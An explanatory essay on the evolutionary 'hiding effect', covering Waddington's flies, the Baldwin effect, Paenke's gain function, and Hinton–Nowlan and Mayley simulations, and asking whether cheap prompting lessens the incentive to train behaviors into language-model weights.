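# The hiding effect: does cheap prompting weaken the pressure to train behaviors into model weights?

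## Learned behavior, inherited behavior and the move from prompts to weights

In evolutionary theory, the hiding effect occurs when animals learn a useful behavior so well that those with poor genes for it do about as well as those with good ones. Natural selection then does much less to spread the good genes, and the behavior can stay learned for many generations without becoming inborn. Researchers developed the idea for animals and simulated organisms, but it may also be relevant to large language models, because a developer can likewise get a behavior either by prompting the model every time or by training the behavior into its weights.

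A furniture shop that answers customers through a language model might begin every request with the same 4,000 tokens of instructions, covering the returns policy, the tone of replies and which complaints a human should handle. (A token is usually a short word or part of a longer one, so this is roughly 3,000 English words.) At 10,000 requests a day, the shop would send 40 million tokens of identical instructions daily. It could instead pay once to train the model to follow the instructions without being sent them, then send only the customer's question.

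If prompting and training produce equally good answers, customers have no reason to prefer one. The shop's main reason to train is then the expense of sending the instructions repeatedly. Prompt caching can lower that expense because the provider stores its computation on a repeated opening and charges less to reuse it. Cheap prompting may weaken the pressure to train behaviors into models, as easy learning weakens selection on genes. This hypothesis rests on analogy, and nobody appears to have tested it directly across successive generations of models. There is evidence about evolution, training, prices and what developers do, but findings about one don't establish what happens in another.

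### Genes, traits and selection

In the biological half of the analogy, Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* defines the genotype as an individual's genetic constitution, which is DNA in a living organism and typically a string of bits in a simulated one. Genotype and environment together produce the phenotype, the individual's observable characteristics, including behavior. Fitness is reproductive success. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, define it as the average number of offspring, since any single animal may be lucky or unlucky. Selection is the process by which genotypes with higher fitness become more common.

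Only relative fitness matters here. If every genotype in a population suddenly leaves twice as many offspring, the proportions stay where they were.

Plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. For example, skin tans in the sun and forms a callus where something rubs it. Learning is the form of plasticity that matters most here.

Traits do not divide cleanly into learned and innate ones. The philosopher David Papineau points out that genes alone determine nothing beyond the genome itself, since even basic organs fail to form properly in a strange enough environment. His *Social Learning and the Baldwin Effect* therefore treats a trait as more innate the wider the range of conditions in which it reliably appears. The same scale can be applied to a language model's behavior, which may require a long instruction, a short reminder, or no prompting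 at all.

### Waddington's flies

In genetic assimilation, a trait that organisms first acquire during life becomes genetically specified over generations. C. H. Waddington's *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953) reported the classic demonstration, which used fruit flies from a wild Edinburgh strain.

A fruit fly's wing has a small vein, the posterior crossvein, that joins two of the long ones. In the Edinburgh strain, it was always intact under normal conditions. Waddington heated pupae to 40 °C for four hours, roughly a day into the pupal stage, and about a third of the first batch grew wings with the crossvein broken or missing. He bred two lines from this batch and repeated the heat shock in every generation. For one line he bred only from flies that had lost the crossvein after the heat, and for the other only from flies that had kept it.

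Selection worked in both directions, though unevenly. By the twentieth generation, the shock disrupted the vein in almost 98% of flies in the first line. Part of the rise came from better timing, as Waddington heated pupae only at their most sensitive age from the fifth generation on. In the second line, the share fell below 7% by generation 16 and then climbed again, which Waddington could not easily explain.

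The experiment became famous for its results in flies that were never exposed to the heat. In every generation, Waddington reared some of the first line's pupae at normal temperatures and inspected their wings. All of them had the vein for thirteen generations, but a few lacked it in the fourteenth. By the sixteenth, 1 to 2% lacked it, and Waddington began to mate these flies with one another. Further selection produced four lines in which between 67% and 95% of flies showed the defect at the normal temperature of 25 °C.

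The founding strain already contained many gene variants that made the crossvein slightly more likely to fail, but no fly carried enough of them to lose the vein without heat. Heating made some flies lose it, and those flies tended to carry more of the variants. Breeding from them concentrated the variants until a few offspring lost the vein without being heated, so no fly had inherited the effects of its parents' heating. Crosses between the lines supported this account by tracing the trait to several genes on more than one chromosome. Waddington saw no need to suppose new mutations, because selection had begun to work at once and so few generations could hardly have supplied as many mutations as the result required.

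Several biologists have since repeated the experiment successfully, according to Nijhout in *Genetic assimilation, robustness and plasticity are key processes*. A later study by Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues, described on the genetics blog Genes to Genomes, followed Waddington's procedure with modern sequencing and found that new mutations can also drive the change, which complicates the original explanation. The flies provide limited evidence about adaptation, because a broken vein does not help a fly survive heat. Waddington chose the trait arbitrarily and did the selecting, so the experiment shows that assimilation can happen under strong selection but not how often it happens in nature. In a later experiment that was closer to natural adaptation, Waddington raised larvae on near-lethal concentrations of salt for 21 generations and bred from the best survivors. The resulting strains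 tolerated up to twice the salinity of seawater.

By generation 20 of Waddington's original experiment, more than 97% of the heated flies lost the vein, so choosing parents from among those that lost it excluded almost none. Flies that needed the heat to lose the vein were selected along with flies that didn't, so this selection could no longer favor the flies that didn't need it. The difference showed only in flies reared without heat, and Waddington produced his true-breeding lines by selecting among those unheated flies. Heat shock is not learning, but the same logic applies to the hiding effect. When a cue brings out a trait in nearly every individual, selection among cued individuals does little to make the cue unnecessary.

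### Baldwin, Lamarck and the naming of the hiding effect

Waddington's title was provocative because it referred to the inheritance of acquired characters, a doctrine of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck that geneticists had long since rejected. Turney illustrates the difference with a short-necked animal that stretches to reach the leaves of a tall tree. In Lamarck's theory, its young are born with slightly longer necks because the parent stretched. This would require a mechanism that changes the parent's DNA to match its altered body, and no such mechanism is known.

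Natural selection can produce the same result. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed how in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), and Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Osborn published similar ideas that year. In the neck example, parents pass on their ability to stretch, and the good stretchers leave more young. Stretching keeps the population alive while ordinary genetic variation produces some animals with longer necks. If stretching is tiring or slow, those animals do better still, and after many generations long necks are common. Here, the Baldwin effect means this influence of learning on which genotypes succeed. Acquired traits never pass directly into the genes. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan revived interest in the idea with a simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

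An obvious objection is that learning seems unnecessary, because if long necks are an advantage, selection should favor them whether or not anybody stretches first. Papineau replies that learning can matter in special cases. In the simplest, it gives a population breathing space after a drastic change in the environment, when a population that cannot learn may die out before the right genes spread. This shows that the effect is possible, but not that it is common. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) saw no clear empirical evidence for Baldwin effects at the time. They also warned against equating the Baldwin effect with genetic assimilation. Waddington's flies showed genetic assimilation without any learning.

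Learning can keep a population alive long enough to evolve, but it can also weaken selection for better genotypes. Suppose that animals with one genotype leave two offspring on average and animals with another leave four. If both kinds can learn, and the averages rise to 4.5 and 5, every animal is better off, but the advantage of the better genotype shrinks from 100% to about 11%, and its share of the population grows far more slowly. Paenke and colleagues credit the name "hiding effect" to Giles Mayley, who used it in a 1997 paper, *Guiding or Hiding*. Red'ko's *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014) summarizes Mayley's demonstration that if learning is strong enough to reshape the phenotype, and selection acts on the phenotype, then selection may depend only weakly on the genotype, and assimilation becomes less pronounced.

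Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos may show a trait that stalled just short of full genetic assimilation. They probe branches for grubs with twigs and cactus spines. The behavior is largely innate, but young finches still need a little trial and error during a short critical period. Papineau suggests that this last step never became genetic because nearly any normal upbringing provides that learning, so genes that removed the need for it would bring almost no benefit. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement.

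### Weights and prompts

A language model's weights are its counterpart to inherited material. They are the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Training adjusts them in many small steps, each bringing the model's outputs a little closer to a target. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the model answers every request with the same ones.

The input, or prompt, differs from request to request, but one part of it, the system prompt, stays the same. An operator, the business or person who builds a product on the model, writes the system prompt once and places it ahead of every user's message. The furniture shop's 4,000 tokens are a system prompt. Models can adapt to such instructions, or to a handful of examples, with no change to the weights. This is in-context learning, and *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological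 fitness* (2025) attributes it to the way the model's layers transform the input. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likens the prompt to "temporary programming". If a request doesn't include the instructions, the model behaves as if they had never existed.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further after its main training, usually on examples of the desired behavior. People can supply these examples, or the model can generate them while following a prompt, as in context distillation, which trains an unprompted model to match the outputs of a prompted one.

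*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* sets these two kinds of learning beside the biological ones.

In that 2025 paper, in-context learning corresponds to plasticity, and the slow updating of weights corresponds to evolution. Genetic assimilation corresponds to a shift that can occur during training, when a model relies less on its prompt as its weights come to encode the task. The table below uses the first two comparisons and adds the people who pay for prompts and decide what to train.

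| In evolution | In language models | Assumption to test |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Both persist when a single life, or a single request, is over |
| Learning during life | Prompting | Instructions adapt a model much as experience adapts an animal |
| Learning cost | Cost per request of using the prompt | The expense is large enough to change what people do |
| Selection | The developer's choice of what to train | Developers train a behavior when that pays better than prompting for it |
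| Genetic assimilation | Internalization: training a model to show a prompted behavior without the prompt | The trained behavior is the same one that the prompt produced |

Every row is an assumption, and some are weaker than others. Prompting matches learning only loosely and is closer to being taught, because an animal often has to discover what works, while a prompt states it explicitly.

The cost row has better support. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, lists what an animal loses by learning: energy, time spent performing badly, and the damage from mistakes. Mayley adds that the constraints in artificial systems are largely economic, such as development time and computing time. In animals, the losses reduce the fitness of the animal that learns. With language models, the operator pays for the prompt, but a different company may train the next model, and it may even earn money from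 each token the operator sends. Heavy losses from learning therefore put direct selection pressure on the animal's genes, whereas a high prompting cost creates pressure to change the weights only if whoever pays it can fine-tune a model or persuade the developer to do so.

The analogy between selection and a developer's choice has a different weakness. Selection works on unplanned variation, whereas a developer can look at a prompted behavior, decide it is worth keeping and train the model on examples of it. Context distillation goes further and uses the prompted behavior itself to change the weights. Lamarck's theory needed an equivalent step from acquired traits to inherited material, which biology lacks. Internalization in models is therefore Lamarckian, and needs neither a lucky mutation nor fourteen generations of breeding. A single round of training may be enough once a developer decides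 to pay for it. If cheap prompting has a hiding effect on models, it has to work by influencing that decision.

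## When learning weakens selection and when it strengthens it

Learning hides genetic differences only if it helps animals with poor genes proportionally more than animals with good genes. If animals with good genes gain proportionally more, learning widens the differences and selection works faster. In 2006, Paenke and colleagues turned this into an exact test that requires only each genotype's fitness with and without learning.

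### The selection gradient and the gain function

The test represents a genotype as a single number, x, where higher is better. For the animals that stretch to reach leaves, x could be the neck length an animal is born with. The function f(x) gives the fitness of an animal with genotype x that cannot learn. Its slope, f′(x), is the rate at which fitness rises as the genotype improves.

Because selection depends on relative fitness, Paenke and colleagues divide the slope by fitness itself. The result is the selection gradient, a standard measure of the strength of selection:

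selection gradient = f′(x) / f(x)

Animals that learn have a different fitness function, f_l(x), and their selection gradient is f_l′(x) / f_l(x). Learning weakens selection if this gradient is smaller than the gradient for animals that don't learn.

The gain function makes the comparison easier. It is fitness with learning divided by fitness without it:

g(x) = f_l(x) / f(x)

If g(x) is 3, learning triples the fitness of animals with that genotype. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so ln g = ln f_l − ln f. The slope of a function's logarithm is the function's slope divided by its value, and taking slopes on both sides therefore gives:

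g′ / g = f_l′ / f_l − f′ / f

The right-hand side is the selection gradient with learning minus the gradient without it. Since fitness is positive, g is positive, and the sign of the expression depends on g′. Learning therefore slows evolution where g falls as the genotype improves, speeds it up where g rises, and makes no difference where g is flat.

Suppose two genotypes have innate fitnesses of 1 and 2, and learning adds 2 to each, raising them to 3 and 4. The gain function falls from 3 for the worse genotype to 2 for the better one, and the better one's advantage drops from 100% to 33%. If the better genotype starts in 1% of a population that reproduces in proportion to fitness, it takes 14 generations to pass 99% without learning and 32 generations with it.

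The selection gradient describes very small differences between genotypes, but the rule also holds for larger ones. *The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2009) proves it for any finite population, however unevenly its genotypes are spread. The paper measures the speed of evolution as the distance the average genotype moves in one generation. With two animals, the average moves further toward the better one if that animal's share of their combined fitness increases. Learning increases that share only if it multiplies the better animal's fitness by more than the other's. The proof then adds animals one at a time and shows that the conclusion still holds after each addition. It assumes that animals reproduce in proportion to fitness, that mutation favors neither direction, and that neither fitness nor the gain function changes direction within the population's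 range of genotypes.

### Gains that shrink, stay constant or grow

In the simplest version of the test, fitness with learning is innate fitness plus the amount that learning adds. The table shows the same two genotypes with several different amounts added.

| Effect of learning on fitness | Worse genotype | Better genotype | Advantage of the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1 | 2 | 100% |
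| Adds 2 to the worse, 1.5 to the better | 3 | 3.5 | 17% |
| Adds 2 to each | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| Adds the square root of innate fitness | 2 | 3.41 | 71% |
| Adds an amount equal to innate fitness | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| Adds the square of innate fitness | 2 | 6 | 200% |
| Takes 0.5 from each | 0.5 | 1.5 | 200% |

A benefit from learning that shrinks as genotypes improve always weakens selection. A constant benefit also weakens it, because two extra offspring triple the total for an animal that would have had one but only double it for an animal that would have had two. For the same reason, a constant loss strengthens selection, as could happen if learning reduced every animal's number of offspring by the same amount.

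When learning benefits better genotypes more, it strengthens selection if the benefit grows faster than innate fitness in percentage terms, and weakens selection if it grows more slowly. If innate fitness is x^c and learning adds x^b, the gain function (total fitness divided by innate fitness) is 1 + x^(b−c), which rises with x when b is larger than c and falls when b is smaller. *Dynamics of Evolution and Learning* (Paenke, 2008) illustrates both outcomes with two genotypes whose innate fitnesses are 0.5 and 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. One kind of learning raises the ratio to 1.9 and another lowers it to 1.2, although the better genotype gains more offspring in both cases.

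When learning improves every animal's behavior by the same amount, its effect on selection depends on how fitness changes with behavior. Paenke and colleagues show that this kind of learning slows evolution where the logarithm of fitness rises less and less steeply as behavior improves, and speeds it up where the logarithm rises more and more steeply.

They tested this on an S-shaped fitness curve. A fixed amount of learning gives better genotypes a smaller percentage gain in fitness all along the curve, even in the lower half, where each further improvement in behavior adds more fitness than the last. In simulations with 100 individuals, this kind of learning slowed evolution in both halves. When better genotypes were allowed to learn more, the percentage gain rose to a peak slightly past the middle of the S and then fell. The learning population's lead over a non-learning one grew for about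 159 generations and then stopped growing. The same kind of learning can therefore speed up evolution at first and slow it down later.

### Early and late learners

So far, each animal has enjoyed the full benefit of learning from birth. Real animals spend part of their lives performing badly while they learn. Paenke and colleagues account for this by adding up fitness over the whole lifetime. If all animals follow the same learning curve, the lifetime gain is:

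G(x) = 1 + (g(x) − 1) × A

A is the share of the full benefit that an animal collects over its life. If A is positive, G rises where g rises and falls where g falls. The learning curve therefore changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

In the example with innate fitnesses of 1 and 2, the better genotype's advantage fell to 33% because both animals had the full benefit of learning from birth. If they learn most of the behavior early in life and get 80% of the benefit, the advantage is 38%. If they learn at a steady pace and get half the benefit, it is 50%. If they learn so late that they get only 20%, it is 71%, so learning hides much less of the difference between the genotypes.

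The researchers tested this prediction in six simulated environments, labeled E1 to E6. Each population had 100 asexual individuals, each with a genotype x between 0 and 1, and all initial genotypes were below 0.1. Innate fitness equaled x. Learning eventually added the square root of x in E1, E2 and E3, and x squared in E4, E5 and E6. Individuals learned early in E1 and E4, steadily in E2 and E5, and late in E3 and E6.

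On average across 100 runs of 250 generations each, learning slowed evolution in the three environments with square roots and sped it up in the three with squares. Both effects were stronger the earlier learning came, and strongest in comparison populations that had its full benefit from birth.

Learning can also speed up or slow down evolution depending on when each genotype learns. In another simulation, learning eventually tripled every individual's fitness, which would not have affected selection if it had happened at birth. But the worst genotypes learned late, which raised their lifetime fitness by only 40%, while the best learned early and gained 160%, so evolution sped up. It slowed down when the learning curves were swapped so that the worst genotypes learned early.

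### Fruit flies that learned where to lay their eggs

In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) found that learning can speed up genetic evolution in fruit flies in some circumstances and slow it down in others. In *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, Kawecki later described the experiment as the first direct evidence of both effects.

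A female fruit fly lays eggs in small batches and feeds on the surfaces where she lays them, so she can learn to avoid a bad one. Mery and Kawecki gave flies a choice between a jelly made with orange juice and one made with pineapple juice. In each generation, 150 adults from each breeding line spent three consecutive three-hour periods in a dark cage with a dish of each jelly. The researchers bred the next generation from 250 eggs, nearly always from the third period. They always took the eggs from the orange jelly in some lines and from the pineapple jelly in others.

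Flies in half the lines of each group also had an opportunity to learn. During the first period, the jelly the researchers were selecting against contained quinine, which tastes bitter to adult flies and kills larvae. Neither jelly contained quinine in the later periods, so a fly that still avoided the same fruit was relying on memory. Flies in the other lines never encountered quinine. The experiment began with eight lines for each combination of fruit and learning opportunity, plus eight control lines in which the favored fruit alternated every generation. It ran for 47 generations.

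To measure innate preference, Mery and Kawecki tested flies from every line with no quinine present. The table gives the average percentage of eggs the flies laid on the favored fruit at the start and in generation 23, as reported in the 2009 paper by Paenke and colleagues.

| Favored fruit | At the start | Generation 23, no opportunity to learn | Generation 23, opportunity to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
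| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Lines with the opportunity to learn evolved about twice as far toward pineapple as those without it, but only a little more than half as far toward orange. If learning had the same effect in both directions, a contrast this strong would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time.

An accidental insecticide poisoning in generation 27 killed 14 of the 39 remaining lines, which made later comparisons less certain. In generation 46, the contrast between the two fruits was still statistically significant, as was the slowdown for orange. The speed-up for pineapple was not significant in the main analysis, which used only third-period eggs, but became significant when Mery and Kawecki included the second period. All four surviving pineapple lines with the opportunity to learn laid a larger share of their eggs on pineapple (45–52%) than any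 of the four lines without that opportunity (41–43%).

The flies' ability to learn evolved too. The original population showed no detectable response to the quinine training, but by generation 46 both groups of learning lines responded to it. This happened even though the right choice was the same in every generation, when biologists had often expected learning to bring no advantage.

One result makes the speed-up hard to explain. Flies from the pineapple lines learned well when trained to avoid pineapple, but when trained to avoid orange, as their ancestors had been in every generation, they showed no detectable response by the third period. If learning did not affect where the flies laid their eggs in that period, it could hardly have changed how the lines evolved. Mery and Kawecki suggest that the response may have been stronger in earlier generations, or that too few flies responded for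 the test to detect it. Even a response in 10% of flies could strengthen selection if they were the 10% with the strongest innate preference for pineapple.

Another possible explanation is that female fruit flies like to lay eggs where others have already laid them. A fly with a rare gene for preferring pineapple might follow the crowd to orange, so the gene would have little effect. If quinine drove the crowd to pineapple, the gene could begin to have an effect. Mery and Kawecki could not say whether the original 58% preference for orange was strong enough for this to happen.

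The 2009 paper works backward, inferring the gain function from how the flies evolved. Learning sped up evolution toward pineapple, which started from a preference of 42%, so the gain function should be rising there. It slowed evolution toward orange, which started from 58%, so the gain function should be falling there. Learning would then help most at a preference between 42% and 58%. This is plausible, because a fly that strongly prefers the right fruit has little left to learn, and one that strongly prefers the wrong fruit seldom tries the right one.

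Paenke and colleagues simulated populations of 150 flies with a gain function that peaked at a preference of 50%, and learning again sped up evolution toward pineapple and slowed it toward orange. But they chose the peak to fit the fly data and tuned its steepness, so the simulation shows that such a gain function could explain the experiment, not that real flies have one. The inference also assumes that learning works equally well for both fruits, and the asymmetry in the pineapple lines gives some reason to doubt that.

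### Why published models disagree

Theorists had been getting conflicting results for years before the fly experiment. Paenke's thesis tabulates 22 works on how learning affects the speed of evolution, starting with Baldwin's, and finds no general answer. Some report that learning speeds evolution up, some that it slows it down, and several report both. Mayley's 1996 simulation produced both results, and the cost of learning played an important part. *How adaptive learning affects evolution* (Sznajder, Sabelis and Egas, 2012) attributes the conflict to differences in how researchers model the effect of learning on behavior, what they assume about fitness, and the time scale over which they measure the rate of evolution.

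Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation shows how much the fitness function matters. Each individual has 20 genes, and each gene can be right, wrong or open to learning. Only the complete set of 20 right settings raises fitness above 1, to a maximum of 20. Learners try random settings for their open genes up to 1,000 times, and the sooner they find the right set, the higher their fitness.

Without learning, an individual with 15 right genes is no fitter than one with five, so selection has no effect until the complete set appears by chance. Learning makes some incomplete genotypes fitter than others. Under the model's scoring rule, an individual with no wrong genes has an average fitness of about 1.3 with 15 open genes, 7.9 with ten and 19.4 with five. The gain function rises over this range, and evolution speeds up.

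In this model, learning creates a fitness slope where none existed, but it also removes nearly all the advantage of the last step. A learner with one open gene has an average fitness of 19.96, so it would gain almost nothing by having the right setting from birth. A non-learner with one wrong gene has a fitness of 1 and would rise to 20 if a mutation corrected that gene.

D. R. Papaj's 1994 simulation of insects adapting to a new host plant gave the opposite overall result. Each insect is born with a response between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and every learning trial closes part of the remaining gap between its response and 1. Fitness is 1 minus the square of the average gap over the insect's life. Without learning, insects born at 0.2 and 0.8 have fitnesses of 0.36 and 0.96, so the better genotype is 167% fitter. With 100 trials at a learning rate that Paenke and colleagues use as an example,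 the fitnesses are about 0.982 and 0.999, and the better genotype is only 1.7% fitter. The advantage shrinks because learning brings insects with poor genes close to the maximum fitness, while those with good genes have little room to improve.

The effect of learning also depends on how much learning there is. *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection* (Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki, 2007) extends the test to a small increase in plasticity by measuring how the increase changes the slope of log fitness against genotype, which is the selection gradient. Extra plasticity speeds evolution up if it makes the slope toward better genotypes steeper, and slows it down if it makes the slope shallower. The effect can therefore reverse within a single model as the amount of learning changes. In Keesing and Stork's 1991 simulations of evolving neural networks, for example,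 a moderate amount of learning sped up evolution and too much slowed it.

The length of a study can also affect whether learning appears to weaken or strengthen selection. Marriott and Chebib (2014), in *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution*, simulated populations of 50 agents that gathered resources for up to 10,000 days. By day 1,500, the best genomes scored about 34 in a population that could not learn and 30 in one whose members learned individually. Learning had shielded poor genomes from selection while improvements were easy. Over the remaining 8,500 days, the learners' genomes improved by 12 points and the non-learners' by 10, though the learners' were still slightly behind at the end. The later task was harder, so better genomes gave agents a useful head start while others were still learning. Results from the first 1,500 days alone would therefore have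 suggested that learning slows genetic improvement, when it sped up improvement in the later period.

The gain function can account for many of these disagreements, but it only predicts how fast a population climbs a single slope. If there are several peaks, it cannot predict how long the population will take to cross a valley between them. Learning can also change which genotype evolves. In *How learning can change the course of evolution*, Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing (2019) simulated agents that foraged for two foods whose abundance changed with the seasons. When the seasons changed quickly, learning agents evolved to start life as generalists, from which they could adapt to either food. Learning never made an agent a generalist, so evolution was not simply copying the learned behavior into the genes.

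### When a prompt would hide differences between models

To apply the test to language models, let x be how well a model's weights produce some behavior, and let fitness be the performance a developer uses to choose between versions of the model. The gain function is then performance with a prompt divided by performance without it. A prompt hides the difference between two models only if it improves the weaker one's performance by a larger factor.

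Suppose the furniture shop compares two models on customer complaints. Without instructions, one handles 40% correctly and the other 80%. If the shop's prompt raises these figures to 90% and 95%, it multiplies the weaker model's score by 2.25 and the stronger model's by about 1.2, so the stronger model's relative advantage falls from 100% to about 6%. The shop then has much less reason to care which model had the better weights for this task, and a developer that judges models by their prompted performance has less reason to improve them.

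Hiding is especially likely when a prompt brings both models close to a perfect score, as learning did for Papaj's insects. It would also occur if the prompt added the same number of percentage points to both scores. A prompt applies from the start of each request, so there doesn't have to be a long learning period, which would weaken hiding.

But a prompt can also widen the difference. A model that cannot reliably follow a long set of instructions may gain little from it. If the shop's prompt raised the weaker model from 40% to 44% and the stronger one from 80% to 96%, the stronger model's advantage would grow from 100% to 118%. The developer would then have more reason to improve the weights, at least for the abilities a model needs to follow the prompt.

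## How the cost of learning drives genetic assimilation

When every animal in a population can learn a behavior, they may all end up performing it equally well, but an animal born with the behavior avoids whatever the others lose by learning it. Selection therefore keeps favoring genes that reduce the learning needed. The behavior tends to become innate if the loss from learning is large, but if the loss is small enough, genetic assimilation can stop while the behavior is still partly learned.

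### The price of an open gene

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* shows how small the cost of learning can become. Each gene is right (1), wrong (0) or open (?). In a population of 1,000 individuals, each gene starts with a 25% chance of being 1, a 25% chance of being 0 and a 50% chance of being ?.

An individual with a 0 can never complete the right set, and only about three of the first 1,000 individuals have no 0s. *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993) calculates a 43% chance that at least one individual succeeds in the first generation. Once one does, progress is fast. *How to Shift Bias* gives an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations with learning, compared with about 1 without it.

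An individual that finds the right set on trial i has this fitness:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000

Each trial therefore takes 0.019 off the maximum fitness of 20. With q open genes and no wrong ones, one random guess in 2^q is right, so success takes 2^q trials on average. Average fitness is then about 20 − 0.019 × 2^q. (Above seven open genes this becomes less accurate, because some individuals use up their 1,000 trials.)

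The table shows average fitness for different numbers of open genes, and how much fitter an individual would be if one of those genes were instead correct from birth. The last column assumes that each trial reduces fitness by a tenth as much, which is equivalent to allowing 10,000 trials in a lifetime.

| Open genes | Average trials needed | Average fitness | Advantage of one fewer open gene | Same advantage with trials at a tenth of the cost |
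|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 4 | 19.92 | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 8 | 19.85 | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 16 | 19.70 | 0.77% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 32 | 19.39 | 1.6% | 0.15% |
| 8 | 256 | 15.23 | 15% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.87 | 48% | 5.4% |

The last open gene takes an individual two trials on average, which lowers its fitness by 0.19%. Whether selection can act on such a small difference depends on population size, because chance also affects who reproduces. The resulting random change in gene frequencies is called genetic drift. Even without selection, drift eventually leaves everyone in a population with the same version of a gene, unless mutation keeps reintroducing the others.

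Harvey compares selection with genetic drift by calculating 2sN, where s is the advantage of the better version of a gene and N is the population size. If 2sN is far below 1, a population is almost as likely to settle on the worse version as on the better one. In a population of 1,000, 2sN equals 1 when the advantage is 0.05%. The last open gene is above this threshold, with a 2sN of 3.8. If each trial reduced fitness by a tenth as much, that gene's 2sN would fall to 0.38, and the last three open genes would all be below the threshold.

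Suppose half the population has a ? at the last open gene and the other half has a 1. A standard formula in population genetics gives the 1s an 87% chance of taking over at the original cost per trial. At a tenth of that cost, their chance falls to 55%, close to the 50% they would have with no selection. Learners would still perform just as well at the lower cost.

### Why the question marks persisted

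In Hinton and Nowlan's graph, the share of question marks seemed to level off at about 45%. They attributed this to weak selection against the last few question marks. Richard Belew found a plateau near 30% but predicted that the share would keep falling toward zero.

Harvey ran the model 20 times for 500 generations, and between 6% and 20% of genes were still open (?) at the end. In 19 of the runs, at least one gene had become open in every individual. Without mutation, such a gene stays open however long the model runs. Harvey could not explain the 45% and suspected that the hand-drawn graph was only approximate.

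A low learning cost only partly explains why question marks persist. In one run, four genes ended up open in the whole population, even though closing one of four open genes brings an advantage of 0.77%, about 15 times Harvey's threshold. Harvey argues that these question marks spread early, by hitch-hiking. The first individual to succeed can be nearly 20 times as fit as the rest, and within ten generations at least half the population's genes typically descend from it, so its question marks spread along with its correct genes. By the time everyone can learn the task and selection starts to favor doing without learning, few or no correct versions of some genes may be left.

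Fontanari and Santos (2017) go further in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* and argue that the original simulation never demonstrated the effect. Its graph showed wrong genes disappearing while question marks stayed common, so selection favored the ability to learn, as expected. To show that a learned behavior had become innate, the simulation would have to run until the question marks were gone.

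They therefore ran the simulation until every individual was genetically identical, and repeated it at least 100,000 times for each set of conditions. With learning, only 16.7% of runs ended in full assimilation, with all 20 settings innate, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without learning, they estimated the chance of this at about one in ten million.

Fontanari and Santos also varied the maximum number of trials. Raising it makes success more likely but reduces the fitness lost per trial, since the same 19 points of fitness are spread over a longer search. With very few trials, hardly any individuals could learn the task, and the innate version almost never evolved. With very many, genotypes with a few question marks were nearly as fit as the perfect one, and the chance of assimilation fell again. Assimilation was most likely at around 256 trials, when each trial used reduced fitness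 by about four times as much as in the original simulation.

Selection did not push populations toward that best value. In another experiment, individuals inherited different limits of between 1 and 2,000 trials, and high limits were the most common in the runs that ended with the innate behavior. If two individuals find the answer after the same number of trials, the one with the higher limit has a smaller fitness penalty and leaves more offspring. Competition between individuals therefore reduced the penalty for learning, although a larger penalty would have made the behavior more likely to become innate in the population.

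### An equation for the learning cost

In *No Pain, No Gain*, Mayley separates what an animal gains by learning from what it pays. Suppose that an animal with genotype i is born with behavior I and learns behavior J. Its innate fitness is f(I), the benefit of learning is B(I, J), and the learning cost is C(I, J):

F(i) = f(I) + B(I, J) − C(I, J)

If another genotype produces J from birth, the benefit of learning J is the difference between the two innate fitnesses, f(J) − f(I). Substituting this into the equation cancels f(I):

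F(i) = f(J) − C(I, J)

The animal's fitness no longer depends on the fitness of its innate behavior, I, so its genes matter only through the cost of getting from I to J. If learning has no cost, every animal that can learn J has the same fitness, and the gain function falls exactly as fast as innate fitness rises. If learning J costs less for animals born closer to it, selection favors them, and the population moves toward the genotype that needs no learning.

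Selection can therefore favor learning at first and act against it later. Once every animal can learn the new behavior, they differ only in how much fitness they lose by learning it.

The cost of learning can drive genetic assimilation only if it counts toward fitness. Mayley notes that some simulations score individuals throughout their lives, including the time they spend learning, while others score only the finished behavior. In the second kind, learning has no cost unless the researcher adds one. A developer who compared models only on the quality of their prompted answers would also be scoring just the finished behavior. A model that needed 4,000 tokens of instructions would get the same score as one that needed 400, provided their answers were equally good.

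### Mayley's simulation

Mayley tested the equation on populations of 100 individuals with 20-bit genotypes. Each phenotype began as a copy of the genotype, and fitness was the number of 1s in the phenotype. Learning could change a single 0 to a 1. In some runs it had no penalty, and in others it reduced fitness by half a point. Each population started clustered around a random genotype, as if its environment had just changed, and evolved for 100 generations. Each offspring had a 10% chance of a one-bit mutation.

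When learning carried no penalty, about 15% of the final population were born with all 20 bits correct. With the half-point penalty, 90% were, and most of the rest were new mutants whose parents had all 20 correct.

Mayley calculated that mutation alone would produce about 18%, so even the 15% was not due to selection for innate behavior. A perfect genotype that mutates ends up one bit short, which learning can still make up, but a genotype already one bit short usually ends up two bits short, which learning cannot repair. Perfect genotypes therefore leave slightly more successful descendants, even when learning carries no fitness penalty.

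Average scores reached the maximum soonest with free learning, later with costly learning, and last without learning. However, free learning was the least effective at making the behavior innate.

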